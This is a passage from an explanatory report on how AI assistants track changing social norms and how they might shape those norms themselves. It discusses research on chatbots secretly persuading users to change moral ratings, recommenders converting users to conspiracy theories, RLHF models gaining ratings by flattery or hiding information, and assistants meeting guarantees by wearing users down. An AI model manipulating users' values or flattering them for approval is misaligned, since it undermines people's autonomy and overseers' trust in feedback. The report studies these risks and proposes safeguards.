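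Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change to the Spec, and people from several departments approve the final text. The models may not follow the new text at once because of the delay in training. OpenAI also notes that a model can give the right answers in training for unintended reasons and then behave differently in new situations. The company tests its models against examples for each part of the Spec to find where they don't follow it.

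Behaviour can also change before the published text does. On 3 October 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to respond better to signs of distress, more than three weeks before it added delusions and mania to the Spec.

*Thomson* (2026) retrained two open-weight models to follow a different set of written rules, the Public AI Constitution. Both moved much closer to the document's values with essentially no loss of capability. This suggests that developers can adopt new rules without building a new model, although the experiment tested the models only without step-by-step reasoning.

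### Speed, records and manipulation

The four approaches differ in how soon a change takes effect, what someone can later check, and how much a few users can achieve:

| Approach | When it takes effect | What an auditor can examine | What a few users can influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining with a discount | At the next model release | The dated judgements and the discount | Everyone's assistant, by supplying many recent judgements |
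| Profile updates | Gradually, from the next rating | A short list of weights and the ratings behind them | Their own profiles |
| Explicit user rules | At the next reply | The statement that permitted or blocked an action | The handling of their own information |
| Revised company rules | After approval, and often after retraining | The text and its earlier versions | Very little, except through organised feedback |

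Companies can change a deployed model's behavior more quickly by editing the standing instructions it receives with every conversation. OpenAI did this in January 2026 to make GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational. Companies can also undo an update quickly. In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew a version of its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. But fast changes can introduce mistakes. In January 2026, OpenAI accidentally lowered a setting for how long GPT-5.2 reasons and did not restore it until 4 February.

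Explicit rules leave the clearest record, because an auditor can trace a refusal to one sentence. Even PREFER's weights need interpretation, since the system groups similar sentences into aspects and a language model then names them. People matched sentences to the right name 85% of the time. For the Model Spec, OpenAI publishes the source text and new versions in a public repository, though it no longer writes a blog post about every update. An auditor can see when a rule changed, but has to test the model to learn whether its behaviour also changed.

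Discounting makes a retrained model easier to manipulate. With $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 time steps, the newest step has 5% of the total weight instead of 1%. A group that floods the system with false judgements just before retraining therefore has five times as much influence as it would without a discount. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) proves guarantees for feedback from several imperfect sources, provided their total deviation from people's true preferences stays within a budget. That condition is plausible for careless annotators, but the organisers of a campaign can exceed any budget the developers assumed. Limiting how much weight one person or one week can have would help, but the model would respond more slowly to a real change.

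Personal profiles and rules limit the damage because each affects only one person. SocialBot keeps Karli's rules separate from everyone else's, so another user can't loosen them without logging in as Karli. Company rules are hard for a few users to change, but a few executives can change them easily. A public record of revisions at least makes those changes visible.

### Why the convex guarantees don't cover a neural network

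The online learning algorithms described earlier choose an action, such as a level of frankness, and assume the loss is convex in that action. Developers who retrain a neural network instead choose its parameters, often billions of them, and the loss is not convex in those parameters.

A network with two parameters can show this. Suppose it sets an assistant's frankness to $\theta_1\theta_2$, the limit is 0.64, and the loss is the distance from the limit. The settings $(0.8, 0.8)$ and $(-0.8, -0.8)$ both match the limit exactly. Halfway between them, at $(0, 0)$, the assistant says nothing critical and the loss is 0.64. The slope there is zero in both directions, so gradient descent never moves, and regret grows by 0.64 a round. Large networks seldom get stuck like this in practice, but the regret proofs can't rule it out, because they rely on the slope to show how far the current choice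 is from the best one.

Son and colleagues avoid the problem in their theorem by keeping the features fixed, which makes the loss convex in the remaining weights. Their language-model experiments adjust the network's internal layers, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

The theory also assumes that a small change in the loss or constraint has a limited effect. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues that a model trained to maximise a flawed reward may instead switch abruptly to different behaviour. It interprets earlier RLHF experiments as examples of this, because training on human approval produced persuasive answers instead of faithful and correct ones.

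Both RLHF and DPO soften such jumps by penalising departures from the starting model. If the starting model is equally likely to give answers $a$ and $a'$, the ideal trained model gives them in the ratio

$$\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi(a')} = \exp\left(\frac{r(a)-r(a')}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. Suppose people's opinion shifts slightly, so that $a$ goes from 0.02 ahead of $a'$ to 0.02 behind. With $\tau = 0.1$, the model's use of $a$ falls from 55% to 45%. With $\tau = 0.001$, it falls from almost 100% to almost zero. A stronger penalty makes behaviour steadier but keeps the model closer to its old norms.

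Two more steps in the theory don't match practice. Several algorithms move to the nearest acceptable action, but nobody can compute the set of parameters for which a language model's replies are all acceptable. The algorithms also adjust after every round, whereas a company retrains its model only occasionally. A company that retrained every seven weeks, the pace of the Model Spec revisions in late 2025, would complete about 75 rounds in ten years, but the general violation bound for the penalty method is uninformative until about four million rounds.

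### Guarantees that survive

Developers can keep the network fixed and let a convex algorithm control one setting, such as the level of frankness that the assistant's instructions request. The guarantee then covers the setting. If the actual frankness of a reply is always within $\varepsilon$ of the setting, and $G$ again limits the slope of the constraint, then

$$\text{hard violation of the replies} \le \text{hard violation of the settings} + G\varepsilon T.$$

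With $G = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the extra term could reach 50,000 over a million rounds. Requesting 0.05 less frankness than the algorithm recommends removes this term and lowers usefulness by at most 0.1 per round. But $\varepsilon$ was measured on a particular model, and an unusual request could produce a much larger error.

Another option is to keep several finished versions of the model and choose among them at random, with probabilities that depend on past performance. The expected loss is a weighted average of the versions' losses, which is convex in the probabilities however complicated the networks are. If the developers can score all $N$ versions in every round on a scale from 0 to 1, a standard weighting method keeps expected regret against the best single version to at most

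$$\sqrt{\frac{T \log N}{2}}.$$

For ten versions and a million rounds, this bound is about 1,070, or 0.1% per round. Scoring only the version that replied gives a weaker bound. Both bounds are relative to the best available version, which will still offend people if all ten are too blunt.

Testing gives a guarantee that requires no assumption about the network's structure. If people judge 3,000 randomly chosen replies and find no breach, developers can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of such replies break the norm, provided the judges recognise breaches reliably. The result applies only to the requests, model and norm at the time of the test, so developers have to repeat the test after every update and whenever a detector signals a change.

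## When the system influences the norms it follows

People learn what to expect of an assistant partly from the assistant itself. If it flatters them for months, an honest comment may start to seem rude, and the assistant will then detect a stricter norm that it helped to create. The methods described so far don't account for this, because they assume that norms change independently of the system and that it only has to keep up.

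### What a short conversation can change

In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each participant then discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that had hidden instructions to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to neutral topics. The first chatbot argued for leniency if the participant had rated an act above 5 on the nine-point scale, and for strictness if they had rated it below 5.

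| Conversation | Rating before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for leniency (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Chatbot argued for strictness (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Neutral topics (47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Participants found the two chatbots equally likeable and convincing, which suggests they didn't notice the attempt to persuade them. The first fall, of 0.5 points, is 6% of the scale's range. Average ratings of arguing took about 22 years to fall by the same share of their scale. The comparison is loose, because one figure describes individual moral judgements and the other a norm across 22 societies, but it shows that deliberate persuasion can work far faster than ordinary drift.

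A weakness of the experiment is that the chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to move anyway when people answer a second time. The neutral conversations are a poor check on this because their ratings started near the middle, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that ruled out this drift as the explanation. The chatbot was also told to persuade people, unlike an ordinary assistant, though training can reward an assistant for influencing people without anyone intending it.

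### Scoring well by changing people

Regret and violation, as defined so far, depend only on the limits that actually occurred. Suppose people get used to bluntness, so that after each round the limit on frankness moves 1% of the way towards the assistant's level. The limit starts at 0.6, and the assistant always holds nothing back, at level 1. It exceeds the limit by 0.4 at first, then by 0.396, and so on, for a total of

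$$\frac{0.4}{0.01} = 40,$$

however long it runs. Over a million rounds, a bound of order $\sqrt{T}$ on hard violation would allow about 1,000. The assistant meets the guarantee easily by wearing people down.

Regret can also fail in the opposite direction, by being zero when the assistant could have done better. Suppose people accept only as much frankness as they got in the previous round, up to 0.7, and the limit starts at 0.7. If the assistant always plays 0.2, the limit falls to 0.2 in the second round and stays there. No fixed level above 0.2 is acceptable in every round, so the assistant has no regret and no violations. But if it had always played 0.7, the limit would have stayed at 0.7, and every round would have been 0.5 more useful.

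Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose a measure that reveals this failure. They write the loss in round $t$ as $f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t)$, so that it can depend on everything the system has done. For a system that makes no random choices, ordinary regret against a fixed action $y$ is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) - f_t(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}, y)\big].$$

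The second term describes an impossible situation, in which people react to what the system did while the benchmark secretly does something else. Policy regret lets people react to the benchmark's own behaviour:

$$\text{policy regret} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(x_1, \dots, x_t) - \min_{y} \sum_{t=1}^{T} f_t(y, \dots, y).$$

In the frankness example, past behaviour affects the limit instead of the loss, so the benchmark has to respect the limits that its own behaviour would have produced. The assistant at 0.2 then has a policy regret of 0.5 a round, or 500,000 over a million rounds. Sarkar and Sinha's bounds still hold in this example, because they allow the opponent to react to whatever the system does. But the bounds are on ordinary regret, which, according to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), has no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

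No algorithm can keep policy regret low against every kind of reaction. Suppose an assistant can choose among eleven levels of frankness, and the user will never forgive it for starting with one particular level. At least one level must have a 1/11 or greater chance of being chosen first. If that is the level the user can't forgive, starting with it causes a loss of 1 in every later round, whatever the assistant does. Starting with any other level causes no loss in any round. The assistant's expected policy regret is then at least about 9% of the number of rounds, but its ordinary regret is zero because no later action would have made a difference.

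More is possible if people's reactions depend only on the current round and the $m$ rounds before it. Arora and colleagues keep the same action for a batch of $\tau$ rounds and give the average loss to an ordinary learning algorithm as if the batch were one round. Only the first $m$ rounds of each batch then reflect earlier behaviour. If the ordinary algorithm has a regret of at most $R(J)$ over $J$ rounds, and $\tau$ is larger than $m$, then

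$$\text{policy regret} \le \tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

With $R(J) = \sqrt{J}$ and a suitable $\tau$, the bound has order $T^{2/3}$, so its average per round goes to zero, but slowly if people remember for long. The changes Teng and colleagues found lasted at least two weeks, which is 140 rounds for a user who has ten conversations a day. Over a year, the best batch length is then about 460 rounds, so the assistant could try only about eight levels of frankness. The bound is still 79% of the largest possible loss, ignoring constants.

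### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Policy regret assumes that one loss function applies to each history. But if the system changes what a person wants, the person's earlier and later selves may disagree about how well it did. Carroll and colleagues model this with a dynamic reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of situations, actions, the probabilities that an action leads from one situation to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic version gives each state of mind $\theta$ its own reward function, and an action can change both the situation and the state of mind:

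$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

In their main example, a recommender can show a user named Bob conspiracy theories, which would make him believe in them. If it stops, he goes back to his original views. He scores the two actions as follows:

| Bob's state of mind | Recommender shows nothing | Recommender shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | −100 |
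| Conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Suppose the recommender maximises the sum of Bob's scores, each given in his state of mind at the time. Leaving him alone for $H$ rounds gives a total of $10H$. Showing him conspiracy theories throughout gives $-100$ in the first round and $100$ in every later one. Leaving him alone therefore gives the higher total over two rounds (20 against 0), but converting him gives the higher total over three (100 against 30).

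A shorter planning horizon would protect Bob, but it wouldn't prevent influence that is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets clicks right away but later makes people distrust the recommendations, so only a system that plans further ahead has an incentive to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

The same numbers apply to Diana, a user who is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her to exercise, but once she has exercised, she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people would approve of the trainer and condemn the recommender, although the two cases are mathematically identical. The scores and transitions alone therefore can't determine which self the system should serve.

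### Eight ways to choose whose view counts

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a system could pursue when a person's views may change. None is satisfactory in every case.

| Objective | Whose view counts | What happens to Bob | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | The system converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | The system converts him, even in a single round | Ignores all earlier objections |
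| Initial reward | The person's at the start | He keeps whichever view he starts with | Locks in the first view |
| Natural shifts reward | The views the person would have held without the system | The system leaves him alone | Can't help people improve on those views, and can still influence them badly |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but their views must develop as they would have without the system | The system leaves him alone | May rule out almost every useful action |
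| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next round only | He keeps whichever view he has | Allows influence that pays immediately, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | One view that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the choice | Requires a moral judgement, and can still lead people away from the chosen view |
| ParetoUD | Every view the person could come to hold; none may find the result worse than inaction | The system leaves him alone | Often leaves inaction as the only option |

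An assistant that judges by someone's initial view can lead them away from that view. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, but would come to hate the life. An assistant that serves his initial view encourages him to become a poet and then keeps him at it, although by then he scores every round at −10. The natural shifts objective gives the same result, because without the assistant Derek would still have wanted to be a poet.

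Standard RLHF resembles the final reward because annotators judge an answer after they have read it. A model can therefore earn higher ratings by flattering them or hiding information. Regular retraining does not necessarily free people from a locked-in view either. If the developers ask Bob what he wants again after his conversion, he will request more conspiracy theories.

Carroll and colleagues assume that the designers know every reward function and how each action changes it. They argue that this strengthens their conclusion, because the disagreement between selves remains even with full knowledge. Their proposal that the system should do nothing unless all selves benefit requires defining "nothing", which is hard for an assistant that people already use every day. They are still cautiously optimistic, because people often help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of whose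 view counts.

### An assistant that holds its users back

An assistant can also influence people by reflecting their own past views back at them. Tomašev and colleagues model this with three quantities that change over time. Let $E$ stand for the values that work best in present society, $U$ for a user's values and $A$ for the assistant's picture of the user's values. Leaving out random changes, they follow

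$$\frac{dU}{dt} = \alpha(A - U) + w(E - U), \qquad \frac{dA}{dt} = \lambda(U - A).$$

The assistant pulls the user towards its picture of them with strength $\alpha$, while experience of society pulls them towards $E$ with strength $w$. The assistant updates its picture at rate $\lambda$. Tomašev and colleagues call $\alpha$ "alignment strength" because they assume people trust a closely aligned assistant more and so let it influence them more. The full model also includes friends' influence, which doesn't affect the population's average when everyone faces the same $E$.

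Suppose $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$. After a while $U$ and $A$ move at the same speed, each a fixed distance behind. Setting $dA/dt = v$ gives $U - A = v/\lambda$. Setting $dU/dt = v$ then gives

$$v = -\frac{\alpha v}{\lambda} + w(E - U), \qquad\text{so}\qquad E - U = \frac{v}{w}\left(1 + \frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

By default, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are 0.1, $w$ is 0.05 and $v$ is 0.002 per step. The user then trails society by 0.08, and the assistant trails society by 0.10. Without the assistant's influence, the user would trail by only 0.04. Whatever the speed of the drift, this influence puts the user 40 steps behind society instead of 20. A step has no fixed length in days, so the model can't predict the lag in months or years.

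Users have little reason to notice that they and the assistant are both out of date. In the model, they decide how much to rely on the assistant by how well it matches them, and the distance between user and assistant is only 0.02. With the default settings, they use it for 99.8% of their tasks.

The extra lag depends on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\lambda$, so a faster update reduces it. If the assistant updates its picture ten times as fast, the user's lag falls from 0.08 to 0.044. The lag grows if people also learn about society through the assistant, rising to 0.18 if half of what they learn about $E$ comes from the assistant's outdated picture.

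Tomašev and colleagues also simulate sudden shocks. Populations under stronger influence took longer to regain 90% of their earlier well-being after a shock of 0.8. In another simulation, they moved $E$ by 1.5 and followed users for 120 steps. Users recovered quickly with $\alpha = 0.1$, but with $\alpha = 0.5$ they stayed far behind and kept relying on the assistant. About 6% of the gap should remain after 120 steps with $\alpha = 0.1$ and 37% with $\alpha = 0.5$, according to the equations above with the other settings at their defaults.

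They describe the second case as value lock-in, in which people stay attached to outdated values. But they also prove that in the basic model the effect of a shock always fades, so this lock-in is temporary, though recovery is very slow.

The harm can spread if society's values respond to what people think. Suppose $E$ follows average opinion at the same rate as people learn from society. Without the assistants' influence, $E$ then moves at half the speed that outside pressures alone would produce. The default influence lowers that fraction from a half to a third. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

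Tomašev and colleagues propose adaptive alignment, which reduces $\alpha$ while a user is far from $E$ and restores it once the user has caught up. In a simulated shock, this freed users whom a constant $\alpha$ of 0.8 had held back, but the assistant also had to update its picture of the user faster. Otherwise, its outdated picture held them back again when its influence returned. The method requires knowing how far the user is from $E$, though an assistant with access to $E$ could just tell the user about it. Tomašev and colleagues accept that a real system would have to rely on indirect signals.

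### Why less influence always wins in this model

Tomašev and colleagues prove that under steady drift, the combined error of user and assistant rises with $\alpha$ at every setting, so the best assistant in their model has almost no influence. But this result follows from two assumptions.

The first is that the assistant learns only from the user's past. It never knows anything about society that the user doesn't, so its influence always pulls backwards. Suppose instead that the assistant learns from many people and trails society by a distance $\ell$ that doesn't depend on this user. The user's lag is then

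$$E - U = \frac{v + \alpha \ell}{w + \alpha}.$$

With the default settings and a fully up-to-date assistant, the user trails by 0.013, a third of the lag without influence. More generally, influence helps whenever $\ell$ is below $v/w = 0.04$, the lag the user would have alone. An assistant that talks to millions of people might well learn of a new norm before most of its users do. But it might also misread the norm, since few people give feedback and those who do are not typical.

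The other assumption is that people ought to be at $E$. When society changes for the worse, a user who trails by 0.08 is better protected than one who trails by 0.04. The model therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its theorem suggests: an assistant that knows only a user's past will slow that user's adaptation, which may or may not do harm, depending on the change.

### Learning from people the system has taught

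*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a more lasting kind of lock-in, in which some beliefs become dominant and the alternatives disappear. In its model, an AI and its users all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each user combines their own evidence with the AI's summary of what everyone believes, without realising that the summary already includes their earlier view. Users therefore count their earlier views twice, and the AI learns the resulting beliefs and passes them on again.

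Let $N-1$ be the number of users, $\lambda_1$ the weight that the AI gives to each user's belief, and $\lambda_2$ the weight that users give to the AI's, where 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. If

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1,$$

the group becomes more and more confident in a false answer. At or below this threshold, people's own evidence leads them to the truth. With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 on both sides are enough for lock-in. Large groups don't make it inevitable, because people tend to give each opinion less weight when there are many.

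Developers can make the same mistake when they retrain a model, even though a norm has no correct value for people to estimate. They treat users' judgements as independent evidence, although the previous version of the model helped to form those judgements. A change detector has the same problem, because it will report a lasting change in the norm even if the assistant caused it.

Real data offer some support. Qiu and colleagues analysed about 740,000 conversations on WildChat, a site offering access to ChatGPT, to measure how varied the moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages were. By their main measure, the trend in variety turned downwards after each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers tracked individual heavy users, only two of six measures fell significantly after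 updates. They call the evidence preliminary and suggest experiments that randomly assign users to receive altered answers.

### Current views, reflective views and fixed limits

The simplest policy is to follow people's current views, whatever caused them to change. This respects their authority over their own lives, and no company has to decide which of their opinions are good enough to follow. The argument is strong when the norms concern everyday manners. If people come to accept headphones at the dinner table, an assistant should not resist the change.

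The case for following a changed norm is much weaker when the assistant may have caused the change. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that if a system forms people's preferences, satisfying those preferences shapes people instead of serving them. A company whose assistant followed every change would have a reason to produce changes that suit it, such as a fondness for flattery or an indifference to privacy.

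Immediate reactions can also misrepresent what people want. *Position* (Kazeev and Phan, 2026) points out that people say they value accuracy and honesty in an AI but tend to reward answers that agree with them.

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) propose that systems support changes that people endorse on reflection, that rest on sound information and that don't result from manipulation. They distinguish short-term wants, practical goals, identity and lasting values, which can conflict in the same person. When Alice asks her assistant to order fast food after telling it to refuse such requests, she may have given in to a craving, or she may have decided that her goal was too strict. Only the second is a change she would endorse on reflection.

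This approach can explain why Diana's case differs from Bob's, because it takes into account how each change came about. *Who's in Charge?* describes one kind of bad influence, value judgement distortion, which includes cases where a user adopts an AI's confident moral verdict without thinking critically about it. A user who changes their mind after hearing arguments on both sides has not had their judgement distorted in this way, even if the assistant supplied the arguments.

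But asking people what they endorse can change their answer. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people preferred a medical treatment when researchers described its survival rate instead of its death rate, although the two were equivalent. An assistant that asks users to reflect can steer them by how it words the question. Sincere endorsement also proves little if people can't tell that someone has influenced them, as the participants in Teng and colleagues' experiment apparently couldn't.

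Developers can test whether the assistant caused a change in users' views. They could have it withhold its opinion from a random group of users and later have someone else ask all users the same questions. If views change only among users who heard the opinion, the assistant caused the change. People would still have to judge whether the influence was acceptable, since a good teacher also changes people's views.

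Some limits could stay fixed while other norms change. Kazeev and Phan propose that an AI should be as competent as possible within fixed constraints of factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness. It could adapt its language and manners to its users and let them make their own trade-offs between legitimate values, but it would not help arrange a bribe, even where bribery is normal. The honesty constraint would also forbid lying to users for their own good. Exaggerating a treatment's benefits might persuade more patients to take it, but Kazeev and Phan would let the AI choose only what to emphasise and when, as an honest doctor would.

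The main objection to fixed limits is that they can lock in a mistake. If developers had made most Americans' 1973 view of same-sex relations a permanent limit, their systems would still enforce it today. Fixed values can also make groups more alike. In an extension of Tomašev and colleagues' model, the developer's values pull the assistant's estimate of each user toward them. Suppose two groups that never meet would naturally hold values of +1 and −1, and the developer's values are at 0. If the pull is as strong as the assistant's learning rate and the other settings keep their defaults, the groups end up at +0.5 and −0.5.

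Kazeev and Phan answer part of this objection by tying their constraints to outside checks. Forecasting scores, for example, can measure accuracy regardless of whether users approve. Lawfulness is harder to defend, because laws differ and some are unjust. They say lawfulness means applying rules predictably and impartially, not that every statute is just. They also concede that developers can't enforce honesty much more strictly than society does, or users will choose another product. The strictness of their fixed limits would therefore change with public expectations.

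The lock-in objection is strongest against limits on what people may value. A permanent rule about sexual morality would commit the system to one side of a question people are still arguing about. A permanent rule against deceiving users would leave them free to change their minds about sex, religion or rudeness, and would protect the process by which they do so. It would also prevent some of the influence that makes their current views unreliable. There is therefore a much better case for keeping honesty fixed than for fixing most other norms.

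Even an honesty rule can contain mistakes, so people need a way to change it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* holds that consequential decisions must be open to challenge through recognised procedures. Revising the rule publicly would meet that standard, but updating it automatically from users' ratings would not, because the assistant can influence those ratings.

A system can combine a moving norm with a fixed limit by requiring its action to satisfy both:

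$$g_t(x) \le 0 \quad\text{and}\quad h(x) \le 0.$$

The function $h$ never changes, so it adds nothing to the variation budget. But this fixed limit can conflict with the moving norm. If someone asks an assistant whether it likes their poem, the norm may call for praise that the assistant could give only by lying. Kazeev and Phan treat refusal as the fallback, because it satisfies every fixed constraint. Refusing may still offend the user, which breaks the moving norm. If developers count the resulting complaints as ordinary violations, they will keep finding reasons to relax the honesty rule, so they need to record these complaints separately.
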